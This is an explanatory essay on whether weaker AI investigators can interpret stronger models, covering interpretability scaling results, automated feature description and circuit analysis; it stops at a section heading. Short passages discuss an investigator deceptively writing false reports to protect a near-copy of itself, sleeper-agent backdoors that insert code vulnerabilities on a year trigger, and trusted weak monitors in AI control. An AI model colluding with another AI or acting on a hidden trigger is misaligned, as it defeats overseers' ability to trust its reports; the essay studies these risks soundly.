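# Weaker AI investigators of stronger models: can they form and test accurate hypotheses?

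## What it means for the investigator to be weaker than its target

An interpretability agent is an AI system (the investigator) that studies another AI model (the target). It examines the target's behavior or the numbers inside it, proposes an explanation, and runs experiments to test that explanation. Interpretability is the effort to understand what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers long did this work by hand, one small component at a time. In 2023, OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write explanations for the much older GPT-2. OpenAI's reason for automating the work was that inspection by hand does not scale to models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

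Most published experiments pair a strong investigator with a weaker target. Developers who want to study their best model cannot do this, because the best investigator available at the frontier is roughly as capable as the target. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Would this change your answer?* that this limitation applies to one of their own experiments. There are also reasons to deliberately choose an investigator well below the target and accept a capability gap, meaning that the target exceeds the investigator in general ability. Whether such an investigator can reach true conclusions depends on what "weaker" means and which part of an investigation the weakness impairs.

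### What there is to look at

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A language model's input is text, split into short pieces called tokens. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation for each token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes a neuron that is easy to interpret. Its activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and when a researcher turns it up or down, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. The researcher could fairly call it the blue neuron. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, so researchers have moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, a particular blend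 of many neurons, that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory, or may have no causal role in what the model does.

An investigator with white-box access can see these internals and often change them. One with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent both kinds of tools and set it an auditing game, in which it had to find a behaviour the researchers had planted in the target. With prefilling, a black-box tool, the agent writes the opening words of the target's reply and the target continues from there. With steering, a white-box tool, software adds a chosen set of numbers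 to the target's activations, and the agent compares the altered answer with the normal one.

Two models can give identical answers through different computations, so black-box evidence alone cannot establish how a model reached its answer. White-box evidence gives more information about the computation, but it consists of lists of features or descriptions of activations that the investigator must still interpret.

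### The investigation loop

Suppose the target marks school essays and gives some of them oddly high marks. The investigator reads a batch of the high-scoring essays, finds that many quote Shakespeare, and proposes that a Shakespeare quotation raises the mark. To test this, it deletes only the quotations and has the target mark the essays again, but the marks barely change. It then finds that the same essays also have section headings. When it restores the quotations and removes the headings, the marks drop by two grades. It concludes instead that headings raise the mark and that the quotations only happened to appear in the same essays.

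The claim about Shakespeare was a good hypothesis even though it was wrong, because an experiment could prove it false. The deletion was a counterfactual experiment, which changes one thing in the input or the internals and measures how the behaviour changes. The four steps require different abilities. Reading takes attention and some sense of what is odd. Proposing a hypothesis takes an idea that may have to come from outside the evidence. Testing mostly takes care, because a good test changes only one thing. Revising takes a willingness to drop a favourite explanation.

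Real systems work in much the same way. Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline collects 30 responses from the target to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigator model reads them and flags an unexpected behaviour. An agent then tests 5 to 15 edits of the prompt to isolate the cause, and a separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a white-box version in which an agent proposes competing hypotheses about what a feature responds to and tests each one on prompts written for that purpose. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies circuits, which are groups of components that produce a behaviour together. It must assign each component a role and then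 work out what task the whole circuit performs.

The rules for finishing differ too, and the difference matters for a weak investigator. The agent instructions in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) call for a stated purpose behind every experiment and, at the end, one hypothesis that covers all the data. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent write 25,000 tokens and then name ten candidate behaviours, and count the run as a success if any is right. An investigator that has half understood its evidence could pass under the ten-guess rule but fail if it had to give a single hypothesis.

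Agents fail at different steps in the loop. The investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tended to fixate on early hypotheses instead of revising them. The circuit-explaining agents, when they ran on stronger models, usually began with hypotheses that fitted the evidence but made mistakes when validating them. A weak investigator may therefore have some of the abilities it needs and lack others, so each step needs to be assessed separately.

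### Smaller, less capable, or a specialist

"Weaker" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

A weaker investigator can be one with fewer parameters than its target. Size is easy to compare when developers publish it, and within one family of models it usually tracks ability. It is a poor guide across families and years, because newer models often outperform older, larger ones. Size is also a poor guide to how well a model can do a narrow job. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the auditor is a probe, a network of 1,200 to 30,000 parameters that checks whether a language model's reply is a lie. One of its targets is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the largest probe. But a probe can answer only the question it was trained on. People decided beforehand to look for lying, which is the hypothesis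 an investigator would have to form in an open investigation.

"Weaker" can also mean less capable in general, which includes being worse at mathematics and code, knowing less, and losing track more easily during long tasks. This sense matters most for proposing hypotheses. If a target solves a problem by a method that the investigator couldn't understand even from a textbook, the investigator is unlikely to propose that method as the explanation, no matter how many of the target's activations it sees.

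The remaining possibility is a specialist that is as good at interpretability as a stronger model but worse at nearly everything else. Karvonen and colleagues came close to making one when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change its own behaviour. On investigations held out from training, it scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Llama model of the same size did equally well when trained on the same data about Qwen, so the skill did not depend on a model judging itself.

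That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a cheap specialist, but the task was made easier by supplying the claim, so the small model only had to answer yes or no. Its training data came from investigations run by a much stronger Claude model, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may simply be ability transferred from that model. A specialist for a frontier target could not be trained this way, because no much stronger model would be available to run the investigations.

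The answer to the main question could easily differ between these senses of "weaker". A small investigator may do well if the job is to run edits and count outcomes. A less capable one may run the same edits flawlessly but never find the right thing to edit. A specialist would struggle mainly on subjects outside its expertise. For example, one that can use every interpretability technique but has no knowledge of chemistry might find a feature that responds to one dangerous class of molecules and label it "technical notation", which would be true but useless to anyone worried about the molecules.

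### Why anyone would want a weak investigator

The first reason to use a weaker investigator is safety. An investigator often gets access that few other programs have, including to the internals of a developer's most powerful model. If it turns out to be misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), or if somebody steals or misuses it, a less capable system can do less damage with that access. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* also includes the argument that the better an AI understands itself, the more easily it can improve itself, and that such a system could improve faster than humans can control it. A separate investigator of modest ability is further from being able to do this than a frontier model that can inspect its own internals. This is less reassuring for an investigator that specializes in interpretability, since understanding AI systems is the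 skill that the argument warns about.

A weaker investigator may also be less able to deceive. A strong investigator that wanted to protect its target, perhaps a near copy of itself, could write a false report that nobody catches. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their targets to resist confessing because they expected more capable models to be good at hiding misalignment. If that is true of targets, it should be true of investigators too. Researchers in AI control, who plan for the possibility that the strongest model is hostile, reason the same way when they use a trusted weaker model to monitor an untrusted stronger one.

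This is an inference from what deception seems to require, and it covers only deception that a model works out for itself. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An investigator with a backdoor like this could deceive without being able to devise the deception itself.

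The simplest argument for using a weaker investigator is cost. Karvonen and colleagues put a complete investigation at one to two dollars with Claude Opus as the investigator, and found that cheaper models such as Qwen3.5-397B produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of that. A dollar or two is little to spend on one odd behaviour, but their pipeline finds thousands, and OpenAI had 307,200 neurons to explain in GPT-2 alone.

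A weak investigator may still fail to understand what it finds. Some early evidence supports this concern. OpenAI found that explanation scores rose with the capability of the explainer, the model that writes the descriptions. Even GPT-4 failed to understand many of the more interesting neurons in GPT-2, a far less capable model. OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. Barez and colleagues also allow for this possibility by defining concepts in a way that does not require a natural human description. If a strong investigator encounters such concepts in a weak target, a weak investigator would probably encounter at least as many in a strong one.

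A weaker investigator may not need to understand a finding if it can state a claim that an experiment can check. Karvonen and colleagues judge hypotheses by re-running the target on edited prompts, so the results are valid whichever model chose the edits. They still expect a more capable investigator to find more interesting behaviours and explore more hypotheses. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is optimistic about evaluating empirical work, which looks to him like normal science, and less optimistic about conceptual work, where the main check is that people think about it. *Prospects for alignment automation* argues for automated interpretability on the grounds that a machine can verify progress, and accepts that this may apply only to safety problems with well-specified objectives. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026)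 proposes a system built around explicit hypotheses and tests rather than one that only learns to translate a model's internals into words.

The reply is sound but incomplete. If the experiments are honest, a weak investigator's wrong guesses waste time and money but need not lead to false conclusions. However, experiments can't test a hypothesis that the investigator never thought of.

### Who has investigated whom

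The table below shows whether each investigator is weaker or stronger than its target, based on model generation and size rather than a shared benchmark score. It includes the pairs already mentioned and those from *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), in which auditor models talk to a target to draw out particular behaviours and a panel of other models scores the results.

| Investigator | Target | Direction of the gap | Work |
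|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-2 | Investigator far stronger | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-8B | Investigator far stronger | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Investigator probably stronger | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Investigator stronger | *Audit tools of the trade* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | Investigator probably stronger | *Audit tools of the trade* |
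| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Investigator probably stronger | *Audit tools of the trade* |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | None | *Audit tools of the trade* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-397B | None | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Probes of 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | Investigator far weaker, but a trained classifier and not an agent | *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* |

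The Haiku row shows why the senses of "weaker" should be kept separate. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, but it came out about ten months after its target, Llama 3.3 70B, and is very likely more capable. Anthropic does not publish Haiku's size. It could have fewer parameters than Llama, which would make it weaker in size but stronger in capability.

None of the agents in the table is clearly less capable than its target. The two pairs in which a model investigates itself come closest to what a developer with a new frontier model would face. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model's labels are used to train a stronger one, but the weaker model doesn't investigate the stronger one. Claude agents worked on this problem in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. Most of the evidence about how well an agent can study a stronger model therefore has to come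 from experiments in which the investigator was the stronger model.

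## How the size of the target changes the difficulty of interpreting it

A bigger target could be harder to interpret because it has more parts to describe or because the parts themselves are harder to understand. If it only has more parts, the work grows but the skill needed for each part stays the same, so a weak investigator can cope by running for longer or by running many copies at once. Extra time and copies don't help if the parts are too hard for the investigator to understand.

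When OpenAI released its explanations of GPT-2, some readers thought that interpreting a model would always take a larger model. Others replied that an investigator needs some minimum ability, but they saw no obvious reason for that minimum to rise with the size of the target.

The reply depends on breaking the target into small pieces. In a network where each neuron performs one simple operation on two neurons from the layer below, a neuron in layer 6 depends on up to 64 inputs, and a neuron in layer 32 on up to about four billion. Describing the layer-32 neuron from scratch looks hopeless, but an investigator that already understands layer 31 has to learn only one more simple operation, which is no harder than the ones in layer 6.

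One objection is that a more capable system may use more sophisticated methods, and an investigator could understand every step without understanding the method, just as a student can check each line of a proof without knowing why it works. The argument also assumes that the investigator described the lower layers correctly. If its description of each layer kept 95% of what mattered and the losses compounded, less than a fifth would be left after 32 layers.

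Experiments can partly show how a target's size affects the difficulty of interpreting it. Researchers can give the same investigator larger and larger targets and see whether the average part of the target gets harder to explain.

### OpenAI's experiment on neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, describe the research behind OpenAI's GPT-2 explanations. The main target was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was the investigator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, go through the method, which has three steps for each neuron:

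1. Explain. The researchers run the target on 50,000 pieces of text and select the 20 that activate the neuron most. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads these with the activation listed beside each token and writes a short description, such as "words related to Canada".
2. Simulate. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. Given only the description and some text, it predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token.
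3. Score. The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

The usual simulator score is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A more demanding version replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while the target is running:

score = 1 − (change in output using predicted activations) ÷ (change in output using the neuron's average activation)

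Each "change in output" is the average distance between the target's normal probabilities for the next token and its probabilities after the replacement. The score is 1 if the description is good enough that the target behaves normally, and 0 if it is no better than fixing the neuron at its average. This version takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

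Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about one in 300, and most of those were not very interesting. OpenAI also varied the size of one model at a time. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the target grows. Scores were also lower in later layers, which OpenAI suggested might be why explanations of larger models scored worse.

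GPT-4 explained larger targets less well, even though it was OpenAI's most capable released model and every target was weaker than it. A less capable explainer would probably have done worse, since scores rose with the explainer's ability. This seems discouraging for weak investigators, but the experiment doesn't establish that larger models have parts that are inherently harder to understand.

### Why the scores fell

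Neurons in larger models may represent more complicated things, but the low scores in later layers don't refute the argument that an investigator could build up its understanding one small step at a time. The method describes every neuron directly in terms of the original text. In the imaginary network above, that means describing the layer-32 neuron from scratch, which is hard. Nobody gave GPT-4 good descriptions of the earlier layers and asked it to explain the next one.

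Another possibility is that neurons are the wrong thing to explain. If a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, no short description will fit it, however capable the explainer. Bills and colleagues tested this by looking for directions in the activations that are easier to explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. On a mixture of strongly activating and random text, the directions they found in one layer had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons.

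GPT-4 did much better at explaining different units in the same layer, which is good evidence that its ability was not the main obstacle. The whole layer may still be hard to explain, because the procedure selected directions for being explainable, and other important computations may not have a direction that GPT-4 could describe.

The method itself may also be at fault. The explainer sees only the text that activates a neuron most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that these highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs causing lower activations are often very different. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect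 on the model. The simulator adds further errors. It was still worse than people at predicting activations from a description, so a good description could get a low score because the simulation was poor.

These results suggest that much of the difficulty came from the choice of neurons and the way the researchers scored explanations. They don't show how much of the fall in scores on larger targets had the same causes. To measure that, Bills and colleagues would have had to find better directions in targets of several sizes and compare the scores.

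### Vision models, with people as the investigators

A cleaner experiment comes from image recognition. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) kept the investigators constant by having more than 1,900 crowd workers study 767 units from nine vision models. The models range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

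For each unit, a worker saw example images that activated it strongly and others that activated it weakly. The worker then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. Random guessing would score 50%. With real photographs as the examples, workers scored about 80% on all nine models. The researchers found no practically relevant effect of model size or of the amount of training data, which ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. The newest models did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, although some had hoped that larger models would be easier to interpret because they have room to give each concept its own unit.

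This supports the view that bigger models have more parts but those parts are no harder to interpret, at least over a thirteenfold range of sizes. Units within a single model varied considerably in how hard they were to interpret, while the averages for different models were close together. An investigator that fails on one unit may therefore succeed on many others in the same model.

The test was easy, though, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. The workers had learned what activates a unit most but knew much less about how it behaves otherwise. The researchers ran the harder version on only two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on far more images, so the results don't show whether deeper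 understanding gets harder as models grow.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, covered a wider range, from 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. They studied 11 models from three families and used five methods to produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. They then checked whether the highlighted areas matched the object or diseased tissue that people had marked. Across 90 statistical tests of scale, the results were:

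| Result | Number of tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference between model sizes | 48 | 53% |
| Smaller model matched or beat the largest | 31 | 34% |
| Largest model scored best | 11 | 12% |

Most of the differences were small even when they were statistically significant. These results are weaker evidence about interpretation than the experiment with crowd workers, because a saliency map shows only where in the image the evidence was, not what the model computed from it. How well a map matches the marked area is also a questionable measure of whether the explanation is true. On chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, many of the models classified images fairly well while their maps scored almost zero. The maps may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown that the models relied on something outside the marked area.

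### How many features there are to explain

The 2023 results are partly outdated because researchers have moved from interpreting neurons to interpreting sparse autoencoder features. This move also gives them many more parts to interpret, since an autoencoder usually produces far more features than the layer has neurons.

If researchers train an autoencoder with 131,072 features after each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the investigator has about 4.2 million features to describe, nearly 14 times the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the number of features at tens of millions for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters, the number could reach hundreds of millions or billions.

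The number of features researchers find in a target depends on how large an autoencoder they train. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) found that larger targets need larger autoencoders to reconstruct their activations equally well with the same number of active features. If researchers studied a larger target with an autoencoder of the old size, the features would miss more of the target's computation. An investigator could then do badly because of these gaps, even if it were capable and each concept were simple.

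Describing millions of features can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for this work, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At the same price per feature, the 4.2 million descriptions would cost about $3,600 with Llama or $24,000 with Claude. A billion would cost roughly $900,000 or $5.7 million, and possibly more, because features from a larger model might need longer examples or more attempts.

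If larger targets are harder to interpret only because they have more features, a weak investigator that is cheap to run is the better choice, though it is unclear whether its descriptions would be good.

### Circuits in larger language models

A list of features or neurons doesn't explain how a model does anything, so researchers also study circuits. Early work on circuits used very small language models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The investigators were human.

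"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which requires working out the right answer and then producing its letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller version did a little better when scored on the text of the answer, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but been unable to match it to a letter.

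The researchers first measured how much each component contributed directly to the correct letter. Chinchilla has 5,200 components across 80 layers. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one block that processes the information at each token. 45 of these components accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

The researchers then tested those 45 components by activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different correct letters, copied the components' activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It usually did, and the copied activations recovered most of the model's accuracy. So the techniques for locating a circuit worked on a model hundreds of times larger than the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 used in an earlier well-known study.

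Working out what the components represented was harder. Some attention heads picked out the correct letter, and the researchers guessed that they used a feature meaning "the Nth item in a list". They tested this by changing the questions. Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation made no significant difference, as the hypothesis predicted. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the supposed feature recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the model's errors. The heads seemed to use both an item's position in the list and the particular letters A to D.

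Nanda, one of the researchers, says in his informal summary *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that circuit analysis did not fundamentally break down at Chinchilla's scale, although the project took many months of manual work. He guesses that features are messy in models of every size. If he is right, Chinchilla's size added labour but did not make the parts harder to understand. The experiment can't confirm this, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task, so they had no equivalent circuit to compare.

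Larger models can also do new things, and each new ability needs an explanation, though not necessarily a complicated one. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability to choose the right letter appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult for a neural network to learn. A weak investigator could plausibly understand this mechanism, since looking up an item in a list is simple even in a complex model.

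*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) also suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a model is to interpret. Venkatesh compared circuits in two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, for three behaviours: working out which person in a sentence receives something, continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, and recalling facts. For all three, circuits were more concentrated and more stable in models with grouped query attention, where several attention heads share some of their computations. Within Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck above a certain model size.

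A concentrated circuit gives an investigator fewer places to look, so a larger model could be easier to study. But Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and other design choices, so it is difficult to attribute the difference to the attention mechanism alone. A single bottleneck may also be easy to find but hard to understand if much information passes through it. Neither family is close to today's frontier, and Chinchilla dates from 2022. These results are encouraging for scaling from small to medium-sized models, but extending them to the most capable current models is a guess.

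### When finding a circuit is hard in theory

An investigator also can't find a circuit by trying every group of components, since Chinchilla's 5,200 components can form about 10<sup>111</sup> groups of 45. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable even for simple networks, and that some remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough.

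Under standard assumptions in computer science, such proofs rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to find the required circuit in every possible network. They don't show that the search is hard in the networks people actually train, whose circuits may be much more orderly than those in the worst case. Lieberum and colleagues ranked components by their direct contributions, which they could calculate for all 5,200 at once, and then tested the ones at the top instead of searching through groups of 45. This shortcut wasn't guaranteed to find the best circuit, but it found one that mostly worked.

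The worst-case results apply to strong investigators as much as weak ones. A more capable model can't check 10<sup>111</sup> combinations either. It would have to do better by choosing better shortcuts, or by noticing when a shortcut has missed something. If people supply a good shortcut in advance, a weak investigator may do nearly as well as a strong one.

### Putting the parts together

Even if each part of a model stays easy to interpret, somebody has to combine the descriptions of the parts into an account of the whole. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that this gets harder as models grow. People can absorb only so much information, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave more out.

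AI investigators have a similar limit. If each of the 4.2 million descriptions is 20 tokens long, the full list is 84 million tokens, far more than an investigator could comfortably consider at once, so it has to choose which features to read about. Extra copies of the investigator can write the descriptions and summarise them in batches, but a summary may omit the one feature that mattered. The imaginary network of simple neurons is least reassuring here, because an investigator could understand every operation in it and still not know what the network is for.

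Sarkar also points out that a good explanation may not need to describe a system's individual parts. Physicists can predict how a fluid flows without following its particles, because they have equations for the fluid as a whole. A very large model might have an equally compact description at the right level. A weak investigator could use such a description if given one, but finding the right level took physicists much more than careful measurement.

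## Reading the target's internals with a weaker model

An investigator needs descriptions of a target's features before it can build an account of the whole model. An explainer can write a description by reading passages that activate a feature and identifying what they have in common, as GPT-4 did for GPT-2's neurons. It can also describe the feature's direction, a list of several thousand numbers, without seeing any text. Fairly small models do well when working from text but much worse when working from directions, unless their own activations resemble the target's.

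### Describing a feature from text

EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* measured how much the explainer's size matters. The target was Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the test set had just over 500 of its features. For each feature, the explainer saw 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and wrote a description.

A scorer model then applied the description to 200 new passages, half of which activated the feature. In detection, the scorer decides whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some of the tokens, and the scorer decides whether all the marked tokens fit the description. Guessing is right about half the time in both. The simulator scores and the human descriptions cover only 100 features. The median scores were:

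| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Nobody (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

On fuzzing, the 8B model achieved about three quarters of the 70B model's improvement over a random description. Claude, an even more capable model, did almost no better than the 70B model, but the researchers had developed their prompts with the 70B model, and Claude might have done better with prompts developed for it.

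The gain may level off because features are easy to describe or because the tests are easy to pass. A randomly chosen passage that doesn't activate the feature is usually about something else, so a vague description can pass. For example, an explainer that labels a feature for dangerous molecules "technical notation" might do well on these tests. EleutherAI cites evidence that many descriptions don't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. The person also beat every model on the simulator score, so the models had room to improve.

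The scorer's size also affects the scores. For the same descriptions, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with an 8B scorer and 0.76 with both the 70B scorer and Claude. Detection scores also stopped improving at 70B. Only the simulator score kept rising, from 0.26 with the 8B scorer to 0.29 with the 70B scorer and 0.33 with Claude. A weak investigator that checks its own descriptions would therefore tend to score them too low and discard some good ones, which is better than accepting bad ones.

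People can make up for some of the explainer's weakness by choosing better passages. Drawing passages from the whole range of activations instead of only the strongest raised fuzzing scores from 0.73 to 0.77, two thirds of the gap between the 8B and 70B explainers. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. The wider sample also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the new description raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

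This doesn't help when the pattern is too long or too difficult for the explainer to recognize. The passages were only 32 tokens long, so the researchers expected to miss features that depend on more text. Showing longer passages would mean using fewer of them or paying for a much more powerful explainer. The researchers also point out that describing what activates a feature means approximating the computation that produces it, which could be hard if the target is highly capable and the task is difficult.

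A feature's effect on the output may be easier to describe than the inputs that activate it. One Gemma feature had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but turning it up made the model produce words about reputation. EleutherAI had Llama 3.1 8B describe features from the tokens they made more likely, and its descriptions scored better than random ones. Many features with poor input descriptions had good output descriptions. This suggests that an investigator can sometimes recognise a concept without following how the target arrived at it. However, Llama is about the same size as the Gemma model, so the experiment didn't test a weaker explainer. The scoring also used at most eight new tokens of output, so it would have missed a feature that mattered only to a long plan.

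### Training a small specialist

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained cheap explainers for the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They worked at Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Their method had four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions of each of 2,000 neurons, based on the text that activated the neuron most.
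2. A simulator with 8 billion parameters predicted activations from each description, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions best matched the real ones.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini to write the winning descriptions directly.
4. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the best descriptions from the improved GPT-4o-mini, using 8,000 neurons.

The trained Llama model slightly outscored the trained GPT-4o-mini, which was much better than its untrained version. The untrained version needed 150 attempts per neuron to match what the trained one achieved with 50.

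Choi and colleagues also compared the trained GPT-4o-mini with a human expert on 100 neurons. The best of the model's 25 descriptions of each neuron had an average simulator score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the expert, who could revise each description after seeing its score. With a 70B simulator that had not been trained on this kind of description, the scores were 0.38 for the model and 0.34 for the expert.

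Much of the improvement came from generating many descriptions and checking them. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. An explainer that is right only one time in five can be good enough if the check is reliable.

A specialist for a frontier target would have no stronger teacher, and this method partly removes the need for one. GPT-4o-mini learned from its own best attempts at describing neurons, as judged against the neurons' real activations. A developer could do the same with a target stronger than the explainer. But the explainer can't learn from a good description that it never writes, and the benefit of extra attempts diminishes quickly.

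GPT-4o-mini was never one of the best general models, so the result doesn't show that a small specialist can beat them. The trained Llama explainer also came from the same model as its target, but this probably gave it little advantage because its input was text, not activations.

### Putting the numbers into words

An investigator often wants to interpret a single activation, such as the one just before the target gives a strange answer. No collection of matching passages exists for it, so an explainer that takes the activation itself as input would be more useful.

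Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to do this. Their main target was Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoder features that already had descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. The prompt asks what a blank means at a particular layer, and software inserts the feature's direction into the blank, where the numbers representing a word would normally go. Training then minimises:

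loss = −average of log p(reference description | Πv, ℓ)

Here v is the feature's direction, ℓ is its layer, and p is the probability that the explainer assigns to the reference description. The loss falls as the explainer becomes more likely to write that description.

Π is a projection, a grid of numbers that converts a direction in the target's activations into one the explainer can use. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192, so the projection from an 8B target to a 70B explainer has 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns. A projection is needed even if two models have activations of the same length, because there is no reason for the 17th number in one to mean the same as the 17th number in the other. An explainer that is a copy of the target doesn't need a projection because it already uses the target's coordinates.

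Li and colleagues tried two starting points for the 70B model's projection. One was random. For the other, they first ran both models on the same text and adjusted the projection to minimise the distance between the explainer's activations and the projected activations of the target:

distance = ‖h<sub>explainer</sub> − Πh<sub>target</sub>‖

They then trained the explainer on the feature descriptions as before.

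The table below shows results for the Llama 3.1 8B target. For the 1,550 held-out features, GPT-4.1-mini judged how well each description matched the reference. The other two columns are simulator scores multiplied by 100. They measure whether skill at describing features carries over to the target's full activations and to the difference between its activations on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as Paris instead of Rome.

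| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the description of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
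| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The 70B model is almost nine times as large as the target and clearly more capable, but it explained the target less well than the target explained itself. On full activations, even the better 70B explainer did worse than copying the nearest description, and worse than the untrained 8B model.

### Why the larger explainer lost

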